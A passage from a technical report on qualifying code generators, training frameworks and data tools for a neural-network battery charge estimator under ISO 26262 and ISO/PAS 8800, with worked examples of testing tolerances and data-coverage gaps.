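Embedded Coder has the clearest certificate of the commercial generators that can handle networks, and production engineers already use it to convert networks. According to MathWorks, Mercedes-Benz engineers used it to turn TensorFlow models into C code that complies with AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for vehicle software.

It is less clear whether the certificate covers the neural network. Besides Embedded Coder, MathWorks' list for its certification kit includes MATLAB and Simulink from R2022b, but it does not include Deep Learning Toolbox or MATLAB Coder, and it names no network layers. MathWorks' *Generate Generic C Code Using The Stateful Predict Block in Simulink* shows how to generate C for a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, in R2024a or later. That release is within the certified range for Embedded Coder,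 but the block comes from Deep Learning Toolbox, so using a certified release does not establish that the certificate covers the network.

A supplier might be able to argue that the qualification package covers Deep Learning Toolbox. MathWorks' *IEC Certification Kit Supported Standards and Products* says the package assumes users may work with extensions to MATLAB and Simulink, and gives two other toolboxes as examples. Deep Learning Toolbox could be another such extension, but the supplier should ask MathWorks or TÜV SÜD to confirm this in writing for the exact blocks, release and library setting. MathWorks also warns on the same page that certified or qualified tools do not ensure the safety of the software or the system.

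MathWorks' *Block Usage*, part of its modelling guidelines for high-integrity systems, advises engineers to use only blocks that support code generation and to avoid any that the company marks as not recommended for production code. A block can meet both conditions without appearing in any certificate.

Instead of neural blocks, engineers could build the battery network from ordinary Simulink blocks that multiply, add and take a maximum. Embedded Coder would then do the kind of work its qualification was written for, although someone would have to check that all 353 parameters were in the right places. Ordinary blocks can also have faults. MathWorks lists one that could make the block that takes a maximum give a wrong output for fixed-point inputs under a particular code generation setting, which could affect a quantised version of this network.

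Neural accelerators need similar care. MathWorks offers code generation for the parallel processing unit in Infineon's AURIX TC4x chips. The processor-specific Embedded Coder fault on MathWorks' list of fixes left some constant signals uninitialised on that unit.

dSPACE has a certified generator and a neural generator, but they are separate products. The certified one is TargetLink, which turns block diagrams into C. According to dSPACE's *More Information about TargetLink*, TÜV SÜD has certified it for all ASILs for more than 15 years, based on its development process, the handling of problems and its fitness for safety-related work. The neural one is Neural Net Coder, which dSPACE's *From AI Model to Production Code* (2026) announced in July, with battery-state sensors among its typical uses. The company planned to make it available from mid-November 2026.

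dSPACE's Neural Net Coder reads ONNX files and writes C that complies with MISRA. dSPACE does not name a certificate for it or publish a list of qualified layers. The company says the built-in tests support the workflow steps in ISO/PAS 8800 and align with the processes in ISO 26262, which is a weaker claim than saying the tool is qualified. The C code can go into a TargetLink model, but only as a black box. TargetLink did not generate the network's code, so TargetLink's certificate is not evidence for it.

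dSPACE also puts forward a version of the argument from the qualified generator. It states that tests, suitable workflows and "an appropriately certified code generator" can ensure that generated code meets the requirements for software in a control unit. As a claim about requirements such as the MISRA rules, this is reasonable. dSPACE separately mentions the requirements for training and data, which this claim does not cover.

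ETAS sells Embedded AI Coder, which its parent company Bosch developed. ETAS's *Deploy AI models to embedded systems with high quality* (2026) states that the tool supports several network types, including recurrent, convolutional and fully connected networks, and can be used in safety-relevant projects "subject to ISO-26262". According to Dickie, ETAS supplies a test suite, a test report and a safety manual for qualification. Neither document names a certificate or the versions it would cover, so the user appears to be responsible for completing the qualification.

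ETAS also points to wide use in series products at Bosch. That record could support qualification through increased confidence from use, but another supplier would need to know which versions and options Bosch used and which errors it found.

Embedded AI Coder also lets engineers build the code once and load different parameters for each product variant, which suits a supplier with several cell types. Each new set of weights still needs its own comparison with the network it came from, because one set may saturate or lose precision where another did not.

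*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for trained networks, designed with aviation certification in mind. It accepts convolutional and fully connected networks without feedback, so it could handle the battery network but not a recurrent one. It writes the operations in C as the network's description specifies them, and the code's outputs match the training framework's to within numerical error. A separate tool, OTAWA, can then estimate the code's worst-case execution time.

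The team, from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, calls the code "easily certifiable", which is a design aim, and reports no qualification of the generator for aviation or road vehicles. The new work spreads a network across several processor cores, which can delay each other by using the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues allow for this by adding a margin to every execution time. Anyone using this method on a real chip would have to justify that margin.

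Support for ONNX operations can also change quickly. In February, emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) reported that an open-source generator passed 1,416 of 1,802 official ONNX tests. In March, emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reported a pass rate of about 98 per cent on the public ONNX scoreboard. Passing these tests does not amount to tool qualification, and a supplier still needs to know whether the tests for the operations in its network pass in the version it uses.

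### Faults in deep-learning compilers

Recent studies of translation faults concentrate on torch.compile, which speeds up PyTorch models by compiling them while they run. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of those (41.3 per cent) produced wrong outputs without a crash or warning. One such fault kept a large language model from training properly.

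*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 123 faults in TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that turns a Python program into a graph. Of these, 88 were crashes, 7 were timeouts and 28 were inconsistent results, so about 23 per cent were silent. The team then used a language model to write tests based on the known causes and found 23 more faults, 15 of which were confirmed.

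The two percentages differ partly because Li and colleagues counted only high-priority problems, while Yuan and colleagues counted every fixed fault in one component. Both counts rely on reports, and Yuan and colleagues note that people notice and report a crash more easily than a wrong number, so the true share of silent faults could be higher.

An embedded generator, by contrast, translates a fixed graph before the car is built. An earlier study is more relevant here because it covered compilers that also work from fixed graphs. Li and colleagues report that 151 of the 575 faults it examined, or 26.3 per cent, led to wrong outputs. The study still does not give a fault rate for automotive generators, which support fewer operations and often make fewer optimisations.

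Li and colleagues classified 116 silent faults in torch.compile by cause, which is useful to a tester. The largest group, 37.9 per cent, involved individual operations and was typically triggered by unusual settings and extreme input values. Another 33.6 per cent involved memory, often because the compiler failed to recognise that two names referred to the same data when an operation overwrote it. Embedded generators can have both kinds of fault, especially if they reuse memory as ETAS describes. The 19.8 per cent that arose in capturing the graph from Python are more relevant to the export step.

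Li and colleagues ran five leading test tools on a set of known silent faults, and together the tools detected 33.8 per cent. They missed every fault in graph capture because the models they generated lacked the ordinary Python operations that trigger such faults. The battery network uses only matrix multiplication, addition and a maximum, which leaves fewer places where a silent fault could occur.

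### Choosing a reference and a tolerance for back-to-back tests

Back-to-back tests can find only translation faults introduced after the step that produced the reference outputs. If the exporter swapped a matrix's rows and columns, the exported ONNX file and the C code give the same wrong estimate, so comparing them misses the fault. To cover the export step, testers should compare the code's outputs with outputs recorded from the training framework. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues use the training framework as the reference for ACETONE, while emmtrix uses ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files.

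MathWorks separates software-in-the-loop tests, which run the generated code on a desktop computer, from processor-in-the-loop tests, which run it on the target. Only the latter show the effects of the target's compiler and floating-point unit. Hardware-in-the-loop tests then add real inputs and outputs, which can reveal timing problems.

Testers also need a tolerance. dSPACE's announcement says that automatic back-to-back tests ensure the code is functionally equivalent to the network, while its product page says that optimisation may slightly reduce accuracy. Both can be true only if "functionally equivalent" allows the code's outputs to differ from the network's within some limit. Neither page gives that limit, so the project has to set it.

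Deriving the limit from the safety requirement and accepting any difference well below 5 points would hide faults. Suppose the code reads one bias from the wrong place in memory, and this moves most estimates by only 0.05 points. A tolerance of 0.1 points would miss the mistake, although it could have a larger effect after the next retraining. If rounding in all the layers can cause a difference of at most 0.005 points, a tolerance of 0.01 would catch the mistake.

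Quantised networks work best with two comparisons:

1. Compare the original network with a quantised reference model on a desktop computer. The differences are real changes in the estimate, so engineers check them against the error allowance.
2. Compare the quantised reference with the C code on the target processor, and require the outputs to match exactly.

Exact agreement is realistic because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Sixteen products of 8-bit numbers can add up to 262,144, which fits in 32 bits but not in 16. The reference must also define how to round when it converts a sum back to 8 bits, since tools round halves differently.

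The error allowance depends on which version the engineers tested against real cells. If they tested the finished C code, the 5-point limit applies to it directly. If they tested only the original network, they have to subtract the translation error from that limit, as with a block diagram. With up to 1 point from quantisation and 0.01 from other rounding, the network is allowed 3.99 points. Testing the finished code is simpler and leaves less open to dispute.

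A relative tolerance is a poor choice for this output because the rounding error is about the same size whether the cell is 90 per cent full or 1 per cent full. A tolerance of 1 per cent would allow an error of 0.9 percentage points in the first case and only 0.01 percentage points in the second.

### Choosing inputs and finding rare disagreements

Testers can start with recorded drives and charging sessions, but because these mostly contain ordinary conditions, they should add the lowest and highest readings each sensor can produce, readings from failed sensors, and temperatures outside the quantiser's sample. They should also test on both sides of the points where hidden units switch on. Comparing each layer's outputs, as well as the final estimate, can reveal errors that cancel out. Recurrent networks need long test sequences because small differences can build up in their memory.

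A search can find differences that a fixed list of inputs misses. The test program starts from an input, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the difference between the two outputs grows, and repeats. This takes little compute for the battery network, but the search can stop at a small difference and miss a larger one, so finding no large difference does not prove that none exists.

Random tests are also weak against rare faults. If the code disagrees with the model on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

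$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 tests, that chance is about 90 per cent. The controller makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so if the fault occurred at random, it would appear in one car about once every three hours. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Disagreements are unlikely to be random, though. The saturated unit in the earlier example gives a low estimate for as long as the cell stays cold, perhaps through a whole night of charging. A test set with few cold readings would make the fault look rare, but owners in northern Sweden would encounter it every winter.

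With a few low-precision inputs, testers can avoid sampling altogether. If the quantised network receives voltage, current and temperature as 8-bit numbers, it has

$$256^3 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

possible inputs. A processor that makes 10,000 estimates a second can run them all in under half an hour, and exact agreement on every one would settle premise 2 for this network on that processor, from the quantised reference onwards. The price is precision. Spreading 8 bits over a range from 2.5 to 4.2 volts gives steps of about 7 millivolts, and in some cell types the charge can change by several points within one step. With 16-bit inputs there are about 280 trillion combinations, too many to run.

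### What a well-qualified generator provides

With a well-qualified generator, engineers can apply what they learn about the exported network to the C code, within a stated tolerance. They can replay thousands of hours of battery data on a desktop computer and repeat only a selection on the target processor. After retraining, they can rerun automated comparisons without reviewing all the loops again. Hand-written code offers less protection because an engineer in a hurry can easily copy a weight into the wrong row.

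A good generator also makes resource use predictable. dSPACE advertises that Neural Net Coder uses static memory and gives early estimates of running time and memory. Engineers can know the size of the battery network's parameters and the number of multiplications before integration. If they also have a sound upper limit on execution time, they can show that the network will not take processor time from the code that opens the battery's safety switches.

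The generator also makes builds repeatable, because the same version should produce the same C file from the same model file and options. The supplier can archive all of these with the compiler and its settings, and an assessor can regenerate the code and compare checksums with the version in the car. If a fault turns up years later, engineers can rebuild the original software, change one weight file or compiler option, and see what difference it makes.

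## What qualifying the generator does not show

Qualifying the generator supports the premise that the code matches the model, but not that the model is right. If a trained network makes mistakes, a repeatable build reproduces them. When the model is a block diagram, engineers' reviews provide evidence that it is right before anyone runs the generator. A trained network comes out of an earlier process and has no written design for them to review.

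According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, the engineers' choice of training data and loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training, replaces a formal specification. Reviewers of the battery network's design therefore have to look at the laboratory's measurements. A supplier can hand over the ONNX file, the C code and the generator's certificate without including any of those measurements.

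### A cold-weather error that every generator test misses

Suppose the laboratory's climate chamber could not cool below 0 °C, so the training data hold nothing colder, while the car allows slow charging down to −20 °C. (Many real controllers restrict charging well above that temperature, because it can damage a cold lithium-ion cell.)

At a given voltage and charging current, a colder cell holds less charge, because its higher internal resistance accounts for more of the voltage. The network has learned to lower its estimate as the temperature falls. Once it is cold enough that no more hidden units switch on or off, the estimate follows a straight line, and if that happens near 0 °C, almost no measurements determine how steep the line is. Say that the estimate falls by 0.80 points per degree below 0 °C while the true charge falls by only 0.35. At −20 °C the estimate is too low by

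$$20 \times (0.80 - 0.35) = 9 \text{ points}$$

A cell that is 89 per cent full therefore gets an estimate of 80 per cent. The generated code agrees with the network to 0.1 point, so the code's error is at least

$$|C(x) - SOC| \ge |M(x) - SOC| - |C(x) - M(x)| \ge 9 - 0.1 = 8.9 \text{ points}$$

The requirement allows an error of 5 points. If the estimate is still 9 points low when the controller stops charging at an estimated 95 per cent, the cell is 4 points past full.

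The supplier's records could nevertheless look like this:

| Check | What engineers compared the code with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Coding rules | Pass |
| Structural coverage | The code's own statements and branches | 100 per cent |
| Back-to-back tests, including −20 °C | The network | Agreement to 0.1 point |
| Accuracy test on part of the laboratory log | Measured charge from 0 to 45 °C | At most 3 points low, pass |
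| Charging a real cell at −20 °C | Measured charge at −20 °C | 9 points low, fail |

The back-to-back testers were right to include −20 °C, and the outputs matched because both were 9 points low. Hawkins (2025) separates two definitions of a component's inputs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for BSI about recognising traffic signs. The syntactic input space covers the format and characteristics of the data. The semantic input space covers the conditions in which the vehicle has to operate safely. A reading of −20 °C is syntactically ordinary, and testers can show that the code handles it, but they need measurements from a real cell at −20 °C to show that the estimate is right.

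The accuracy test misses the error too. Engineers commonly set aside a random part of their data for testing, so a temperature missing from the log is missing from both the training data and the test data. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned."

A reviewer cannot tell from the network's weights where the measurements stopped. If the supplier had used the 800-entry lookup table instead, a reviewer would have seen that its lowest temperature was 0 °C and asked what happens below that.

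### Other errors that reach the code unchanged

Missing cold measurements are only one way for the model to be wrong. The generator would translate the network correctly in all of these cases too:

| Uncovered matter | Battery example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | A later release raises the charging limit from 95 to 98 per cent, but the network's allowance stays at 5 points. |
| Data coverage | The laboratory charged cells only slowly, while customers use fast chargers. |
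| Labels | The laboratory's reference meter reads low, so the network learns to read low. |
| Training | The loss function penalises high and low estimates equally, though only low ones lead to overcharging. |
| Behaviour outside the data | The estimate follows a straight line below 0 °C and the real cell does not. |
| Change over time | After six years the cell's resistance has risen, and the same voltage means a different charge. |
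| Use in the wrong context | The purchasing department switches to another cell type and nobody retrains the network. |

Some of these can happen after the engineers have finished their tests. If the charging limit is raised to 98 per cent, a network that fully meets its old requirement can let the cell reach 103 per cent. Ageing causes the same kind of problem even if nobody changes the software. TR 5469 describes training data as biased towards the conditions at training time, which for a battery usually means fairly new cells.

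TR 5469 names incorrect labels as one of the primary causes of errors in learning, and testing can miss these errors. If the same meter supplied both the training labels and the reference values for the test data, the network will look accurate when it reproduces the meter's error.

A good average can also hide a dangerous error in training. Suppose the laboratory does obtain some cold measurements, amounting to 1 per cent of the data, and the network is still 9 points low on all of them. On the rest, its root-mean-square error, a common kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, is 1 point. The figure for the whole data set is

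$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 9^2 + 0.99 \times 1^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

Reporting only this figure would make the network look comfortably within its limit. According to TR 5469, measures such as accuracy help engineers manage training but are generally not enough to establish the safety properties.

The word "validation" can also mislead. TR 5469 points out that in machine learning it means checking whether training has converged, so that engineers know when to stop. In functional safety it is a much broader check. An assessor who reads that a supplier used a "validated network" and a "validated tool" may be looking at a record of when training stopped and a set of tests on a code generator, neither of which is evidence that the estimate is safe.

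### Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800

If the errors start upstream of the generator, it seems natural to extend tool confidence upstream as well. ISO/PAS 8800 does this in clause 15. ISO divides the clause's guidance into three subjects:

- confidence in AI development frameworks, such as PyTorch
- confidence in the tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, which would include tools for labelling, data handling and testing
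- principles for training and evaluating models that learn from data

The clause is short, at about four pages, and roughly half of that is about frameworks.

In practice, engineers can use the procedure they already know. Validas considers the principles in clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 directly applicable to the whole toolchain under ISO/PAS 8800, including the tools for developing and checking the model. (ISO/PAS 8800 has its own clause 11, which is about data. A reference to "clause 11" in a safety plan should say which document it means.)

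Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) describes clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 as covering conventional and AI-based tools, with a focus on data-related processes. This seems to conflict with the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, where ISO says the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. Both are probably partly right. If a supplier uses an AI model to label camera images, engineers can still describe its use, list its possible failures and look for checks that would catch them, but the document gives no advice on failures specific to AI labellers.

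Ansys also expects later standards, such as the ISO/IEC 22440 series now in preparation, to consolidate the clause. Meanwhile, there is little practical help with it. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld built their guidance for development teams around five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, and clause 15 is not one of them. Ansys supports clause 15 with three tools qualified under ISO 26262 at TCL3 up to ASIL D, but the product range it describes includes no general training framework such as PyTorch. A supplier can therefore buy qualified tools for much of the work around the network but still has to make its own case for the program that fitted the weights.

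### Classifying a training framework, a labelling tool and a data pipeline

For the battery network, the training framework is PyTorch. The labelling tool is a script that calculates the reference charge for each measurement, and the data pipeline is a set of scripts that merge the laboratory's logs, remove bad records and split the rest into training and test data. All three are TI2, because a malfunction in any of them can change the weights that go into the car. The error detection rating depends on the project's other checks:

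| Tool | A possible malfunction | A check that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Saves weights from before training finished | An accuracy test of the exported network on measured cells, run with separate software |
| Labelling script | Divides by a capacity of 107 ampere-hours instead of 100 | A second capacity measurement and a separate calculation of some labels |
| Data pipeline | Discards all negative temperatures as sensor faults | A count of the records at each temperature before and after |

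Each row shows one malfunction, but a real classification must cover many more. The tool can be used without qualification only if the planned checks would reliably detect all of them.

The training framework is the easiest of the three to check, because its output is a set of weights that engineers have to test against measured cells anyway. Validas reasons this way in its account of AI toolchains, where it says training tools are often TCL1 if robust and independent checks exist. Its guide to ISO/PAS 8800 nevertheless lists training platforms among the tools to qualify. The two are compatible because the rating depends on the individual project under ISO 26262.

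An error in the labelling script can be dangerous and hard to notice. If the script uses a capacity of 107 instead of 100, it labels a full cell as 100/107, or 93.5 per cent, charged. The network then learns to read 6.5 points low near full charge, which breaks the requirement. Its test results still look excellent, because the same script labelled the test data. Reviewers would probably have caught the same error in a block diagram, but a laboratory script can easily escape review because it never goes into the car.

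The pipeline has the same weakness if it prepares both sets of data. To find possible failures, Validas starts from the data properties listed in ISO/PAS 8800, such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness and traceability, and considers how a tool could damage each one. For the battery pipeline, losing completeness would mean missing records, and losing traceability would mean that nobody can tell which cell a record came from. A count by temperature takes a few minutes to write and would show that all 40,000 records below freezing had been lost.

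Validas rates data tools and verification tools TCL3. This rating is hard to avoid for the program that computes the test results. If that program reported the network's largest overestimate instead of its largest underestimate, the network that is 9 points low in the cold could pass with a reported error of 2 points, even if the test data include −20 °C. Validas addresses this by testing the calculation itself with made-up cases, including edge cases such as an empty data set. Here, engineers could supply estimates that are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 points low, plus one that is 8 points high, and check that the program rejects only the one that is 5.1 points low.

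A simulator can move into this group without anyone noticing. If engineers fill the gap below 0 °C with simulated measurements, the network trains on data from the simulator's model of a cold cell, and errors in that model carry over into the weights. The simulator would need far less scrutiny if engineers used it only for quick checks before testing real cells.

### Whether more test data can replace qualification

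Guo (2022), an engineer at Renesas, rates training tools more strictly than code generators in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*. Guo argues that a code generator's faults have a medium chance of being detected, because faulty output would very likely not compile. But Guo considers it almost impossible to judge whether a network trained to recognise traffic lights is correct, either by examining it or by verifying how it works in an application. Guo concludes that the training tool should be rated TD3, which makes it TCL3.

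The comparison is too favorable to code generators, which often produce incorrect code that compiles without errors or warnings. But the rating for training tools is a sensible starting point when the tests are weak.

Guo then suggests that the tool needs no qualification if enough images are used. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the tests may not reveal that the model fails to work as expected, so Guo rates the tool TD3. With many more images for both, Guo considers an error much more likely to show up and raises the rating to TD1, which makes the tool TCL1. This seems inconsistent with the earlier claim that verifying a model in use can hardly show whether it is correct, because more images shouldn't help much if that is true.

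Guo is right that a larger test set is better at detecting one kind of error, faults that are rare but spread evenly over the test data. A network that misreads one traffic light in 1,000, at random, has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 independent tests without a mistake, and practically no chance of getting through 50,000.

The battery's cold-weather error appears only in cold cases, so tests that include none cannot find it, however many the engineers run. If 1 per cent of cases are cold and any cold case would reveal the error, 500 independent tests have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding it, even though an average of only five would be cold.

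Raw counts are especially misleading for a battery. A logger that records ten readings a second collects 50,000 of them in 83 minutes, possibly from one cell in one charging session. Consecutive readings differ very little, so they amount to far fewer than 50,000 independent tests.

The step from TD3 to TD1 has two further problems. First, Guo increases the training data and the test data together. More training images may well produce a better network, but only more test data help to detect a malfunction. Second, enlarging the data sets does not expose a fault that affects both. If the labelling script uses the wrong capacity, for example, the labels in both sets will be wrong however many there are.

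An assessor can still accept TD1 for a training tool. The supplier should list the malfunctions that matter, identify the test data that would expose each one, and show how those data cover the temperatures, currents and cell ages under which the car will operate. Stating that the test set is now 100 times larger does not provide this information.

### Open-source frameworks and variation between runs

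If the checks are too weak for TCL1, the supplier has to qualify the framework. Guo sees this as a serious difficulty for open-source tools, which Guo believes have no quality control. That is too harsh on PyTorch, whose developers review changes, run automated tests and rank the faults that users report. But a carmaker still lacks a vendor that supplies a safety manual, keeps a certified version stable and submits to an audit.

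TR 5469 describes the same split in practice. It calls certified tools difficult to use for AI because developers typically rely on off-the-shelf software. It contrasts TensorFlow, which they use for training, with TensorRT, a certified tool that converts the trained model for use in the product. It also mentions increased confidence from use as an option. That would be hard to establish for PyTorch despite its many users, because few of them train battery estimators with the same version and settings, and nobody keeps a single systematic record of the errors they encounter.

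Validation is more realistic. As Guo notes, the public source code makes it possible for users to validate the tool on their own, though it takes a lot of work. The work shrinks if they validate only what they use. Training the battery network takes matrix multiplication, addition, a maximum, a loss function, the calculation of gradients and one method of adjusting the weights. A gradient shows how the loss changes when a weight changes, and engineers can check it by hand. Take a single weight *w*, an input of 3 and a target of 5:

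$$L(w) = (3w - 5)^2$$

At *w* = 2 the correct gradient is 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6. Engineers can also nudge the weight up and down and measure the slope directly:

$$\frac{L(2.01) - L(1.99)}{0.02} = \frac{1.0609 - 0.9409}{0.02} = 6$$

If the framework reports anything else, it has a fault. A few hundred checks like this on the real network would give decent evidence that the framework calculates gradients correctly. They would show that training adjusts the weights as intended, but not whether the finished network is accurate.

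That limit comes from the nature of training. For any model, a code generator has a correct result, give or take rounding. Training has no single correct set of weights. It normally starts from random numbers and takes the measurements in random order, so two runs on the same data end in different places. Suppose a second run on the battery data gives a network whose estimate falls by 0.20 points per degree below 0 °C. At −20 °C it is wrong by

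$$20 \times (0.20 - 0.35) = -3 \text{ points}$$

so it reads 3 points too high, which is safe for charging. Above freezing the two networks agree to within half a point. One breaks the safety requirement and the other meets it, and PyTorch worked correctly both times.

Engineers can fix the random numbers in advance, which usually makes a run repeatable on the same hardware and software version. Some calculations on graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, so the weights may still differ slightly between runs. Recording all these settings helps engineers find faults and makes the 9-point error repeatable, but it does not reduce the error.

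Frameworks also have faults that produce no warning. Li and colleagues describe one in torch.compile that kept a language model from training properly. A supplier can avoid torch.compile faults by leaving it switched off, and a network with 353 parameters trains quickly enough without it.

Some framework faults would show up in the generator's tests. Suppose the framework's maximum operation lets small negative values through. Training would adapt the weights to this faulty arithmetic, and an accuracy test inside the same framework would pass. The C code, which computes the maximum correctly, would give different estimates, and the back-to-back test would fail. Engineers would probably suspect the generator first before finding the fault.

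### Tool faults and functional insufficiencies

The gap below 0 °C could have come about in three ways:

1. The laboratory measured cells at −20 °C, but a bug in the pipeline discarded the records.
2. The laboratory measured them, and the pipeline discarded them because its specification wrongly told it to treat readings below 0 °C as implausible.
3. The laboratory never measured a cold cell.

A bug in the pipeline, a wrong specification, or a lack of measurements from cold cells could all produce the same network, with identical weights. Only the bug is a tool fault. Validating the pipeline against its specification would find the bug, but a pipeline that correctly implemented the wrong specification would pass. So would one that worked correctly on data with no cold-cell measurements.

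In the car, all three causes produce a functional insufficiency, meaning that the estimate is dangerous even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 calls an AI component's dangerous wrong output an output insufficiency. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld similarly attribute this to limits in how the component was trained or specified, rather than to a software bug. The pipeline example shows that a software bug in a development tool can also cause those limits.

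Because tool qualification deals with malfunctions, it is poorly suited to preventing decisions such as the one not to measure cold cells. TR 5469 has a better method, which is to apply failure mode and effects analysis to the whole training process. Engineers consider how each step could go wrong, including the steps that people perform. "Choose the test temperatures" is one such step, and an analyst who compared the planned temperatures with the car's operating range would find the gap before the laboratory started work.

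The repairs also take different amounts of time. Fixing the pipeline may take an afternoon, plus retraining and new tests. A laboratory that never measured cold cells needs a colder chamber and perhaps weeks of charging and discharging. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld write that late corrections in general take far more time when they require collecting new data, retraining and verifying again than when they only require rewriting code.

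### What the tool-based argument gets right

Someone who defends the argument from the qualified generator could accept all of this and reply that nobody expects a generator to check the model. With block diagrams, carmakers qualify the generator, review the diagram separately and rely on both. On this view, learned components should be handled the same way, and the qualified generator removes one class of error and lets other evidence about the model carry over to the code.

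That reply is correct. Among the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, Hawkins lists one to identify the differences between the development and target execution environments and to evaluate how they could affect the safety requirements. A qualified generator and good back-to-back tests meet a large part of it. Hawkins lists separate requirements for the safety requirements, the data and the testing of the component, and a generator's certificate meets none of those. The argument fails only when a supplier uses it to replace the work on the model. That is easier to do with a network, because there is no diagram whose missing review anyone would notice.

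The generator's evidence also makes faults easier to trace. Suppose a test driver reports that a car charged too far on a night at −20 °C. Engineers can feed the logged readings to the network on a desktop computer. If its estimates are as low as the car's, to within 0.1 point, they can skip the C code and the compiler and examine the training data.

Evidence of a weakness in the network also applies to the generated code. Hawkins requires developers to record the component's known insufficiencies, with the parts of the input space where they occur, and to report them to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For the battery network, they would record that nobody has compared its estimates with a measured cell below 0 °C. Because the code behaves like the network, the vehicle engineers can act on that entry directly, for instance by blocking charging below 0 °C until the laboratory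 has the missing data.

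## Testing whether the learned function meets its safety requirements

Suppose the laboratory buys a colder climate chamber, measures the missing cells and retrains the battery network. The supplier still has to show that the new network meets the 5-point requirement wherever the car will charge. ISO/PAS 8800 describes this work as a cycle:

1. Define the input space.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirement into AI safety requirements that a test can pass or fail.
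3. Derive dataset requirements, then collect and check the data.
4. Train the component and test it.
5. Analyse the failures and correct the requirements, the data or the model.
6. Report any remaining weakness to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system.

### Defining the input space and the requirements

The battery engineers define the semantic input space as one cell type, temperatures from −20 to 45 °C, the permitted charging currents, and ages from new down to 80 per cent of the original capacity. It should also include charge levels from 0 to slightly over 100 per cent, because the charger could overfill the cell if the estimate is too low. The syntactic input space covers the ranges of the readings, the sensors' resolution and the rate of ten readings per second.

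The network has no input for cell age, so age belongs only to the semantic space. The tests must still cover it, because an old cell and a new one can give the same readings at different charge levels.

The 5-point requirement also needs more detail before anyone can test it. If the laboratory's reference value is accurate to half a point, a test can accept an underestimate of at most 4.5 points. The engineers also have to decide what counts as one trial. A charging session is a sensible choice, since thousands of consecutive low estimates lead to one overcharge. They might write these AI safety requirements:

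- Accuracy: in every charging session, the estimate stays no more than 4.5 points below the reference.
- Robustness: this still holds when the sensors are as inaccurate as their specifications allow.
- Consistency: this holds for each combination of temperature, charging speed and age separately.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive similar requirements for software that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. For example, its accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when position errors are up to 5 metres. It must also classify at least 99 per cent of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. How strict the 99 per cent requirement is depends on what counts as one classification. The software computes a confidence score at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification,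 99 per cent accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors in that time.

### Specifying and separating the data

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives methods for deriving the dataset requirements from the safety requirements and names completeness and independence among the critical properties of a dataset.

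For completeness, the battery engineers might require at least 60 charging sessions in every permitted combination of conditions. This table shows what the laboratory has (all numbers invented):

| Cell temperature | New cells, slow charging | New cells, fast charging | Aged cells, slow charging | Aged cells, fast charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 0 °C | 60 | Not permitted | 20 | Not permitted |
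| 0 to 15 °C | 150 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 15 to 30 °C | 400 | 350 | 150 | 120 |
| 30 to 45 °C | 200 | 180 | 60 | 8 |

The total of 1,878 sessions sounds comfortable, but three combinations fall short, and nobody has fast-charged an aged cell below 15 °C.

Independence means keeping the test data apart from the training data. The engineers should set aside whole cells for testing, preferably from a different production batch. If they instead split individual readings at random, almost every test reading will have a match in the training data, taken from the same cell a tenth of a second earlier. The network could then do well by remembering those cells.

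### Requirements, data and tests in the BSI example

Hawkins follows the same steps for the traffic-sign detector in the BSI example. The steps start from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and require the detector to locate each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

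The three original requirements then become one machine learning requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed detections, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. The battery engineers can avoid this problem by reporting the largest underestimate directly.

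Under a second requirement, the score must also hold in rain, fog, glare and different lighting, and for obscured or damaged signs. The data requirements follow from these two. For instance, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. After checking it against the requirements, the engineers remove signs that the UK does not use, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and add synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain.

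The requirement for completeness is harder to meet than it looks. It asks for samples of every viable combination of conditions, and the listed levels give

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. One image of each, for all 43 classes, would take 74,304 images. Some combinations are not viable, but a supplier should record which ones it excluded and why.

People who took no part in development create a separate verification dataset. They include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. The selected model still scores 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. If the car may encounter thicker fog, the engineers can propose to the vehicle team a limit on the fog in which the system operates.

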